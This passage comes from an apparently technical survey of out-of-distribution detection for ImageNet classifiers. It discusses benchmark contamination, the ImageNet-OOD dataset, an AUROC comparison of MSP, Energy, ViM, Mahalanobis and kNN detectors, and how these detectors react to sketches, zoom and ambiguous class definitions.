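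Some published results are higher than they should be. In Wang and colleagues' tests, ViM reached an AUROC of 98.9% on Textures with the BiT network. They had removed four texture categories that overlap with ImageNet, but Bitterwolf and colleagues still found ID objects in 20.0% of the remaining images. To reach 98.9% overall, ViM needed an AUROC of at least 94.5% on the images with ID objects, even if it ranked all the others perfectly. It therefore gave most of these images lower scores than ordinary ImageNet photographs, probably because close-ups of patterns look unusual. A detector that worked only by recognising objects could not have exceeded about 90% overall.

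Results on SSB-hard need similar caution, although Barkley and colleagues' 86.5% involved only 200 ID classes, which should reduce the overlap. Contamination can also reverse a conclusion. *Decodable but Not Detectable* found that one benchmark's OOD set included a class from the training data, and correcting this raised AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

### Image style and new classes

Yang and colleagues study sensitivity to unusual-looking images. Their ImageNet-OOD dataset has 31,807 photographs in 637 classes, gathered by the same process as the ID images. They excluded broader and narrower versions of ImageNet's classes, then spent 20 hours selecting categories by hand and six hours checking for mislabelled images. They rejected "viola", for example, because people can hardly tell it from ImageNet's "violin".

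The results are averages over 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. In the first two columns of AUROC values, the ID data are ordinary ImageNet photographs. In the last two, the ID data are sketches or other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and the OOD data are photographs from ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | Photographs against OpenImage-O | Photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD | Renditions against ImageNet-OOD |
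|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% | 48.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% | 38.9% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% | 35.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% | 37.8% |
| kNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% | 36.9% |

ViM was 4.3 points better than MSP on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source than ImageNet, but this advantage disappeared on ImageNet-OOD, which comes from the same source. In about 74% of pairs, kNN gave a sketch of a known class a lower score than a photograph of an unknown class, so a user who wants to accept sketches and reject new classes would get nearly the opposite.

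ViM, energy and ReAct detected renditions of known classes, such as sketches, more easily than photographs of new classes, even when both were equally far from the training data. Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the closest ImageNet image, using a separate self-supervised backbone that had not been pretrained on ImageNet.

Small changes to an image can also have a large effect on a detector's output. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. ViM had ranked the photograph above more than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images before the zoom, but ranked it above only 61.6% afterwards.

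The detectors were also tested on five ResNet-50s with random weights. An untrained network has no in-distribution classes, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they tended to treat heavily blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID. Some of their response to style is therefore present before any training. This fits the CIFAR experiments on familiar images, in which differences in sharpness probably helped the feature-based detectors.

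Rejecting sketches could still be useful if the classifier mislabels them, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison as failure detection, in which a detector should accept only images that the classifier labels correctly. On sketches combined with ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 76.8%, compared with 64.7% for ViM, 51.0% for Mahalanobis and 47.2% for kNN. The feature-based detectors therefore rejected many sketches that the classifier had labelled correctly.

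These numbers come from older convolutional networks, on which Mahalanobis and kNN performed poorly even with ordinary photographs. A self-supervised backbone such as DINOv3 may be less sensitive to style, because its training varies crops and colours. Neither Yang et al. nor Bitterwolf et al. tested this on linear probes.

It can also be unclear what counts as a new class. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so a cat could count either as a new class or as an unusual example of "animal". Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Semantic or Covariate?* that the usual definition of semantic shift is ambiguous. The ambiguity is greatest for heads with few, broad classes, which include many linear probes. Before choosing a detector, users of these probes have to decide which unfamiliar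 animals, drawings and camera angles the classifier should accept, and then test the detector on examples of each.
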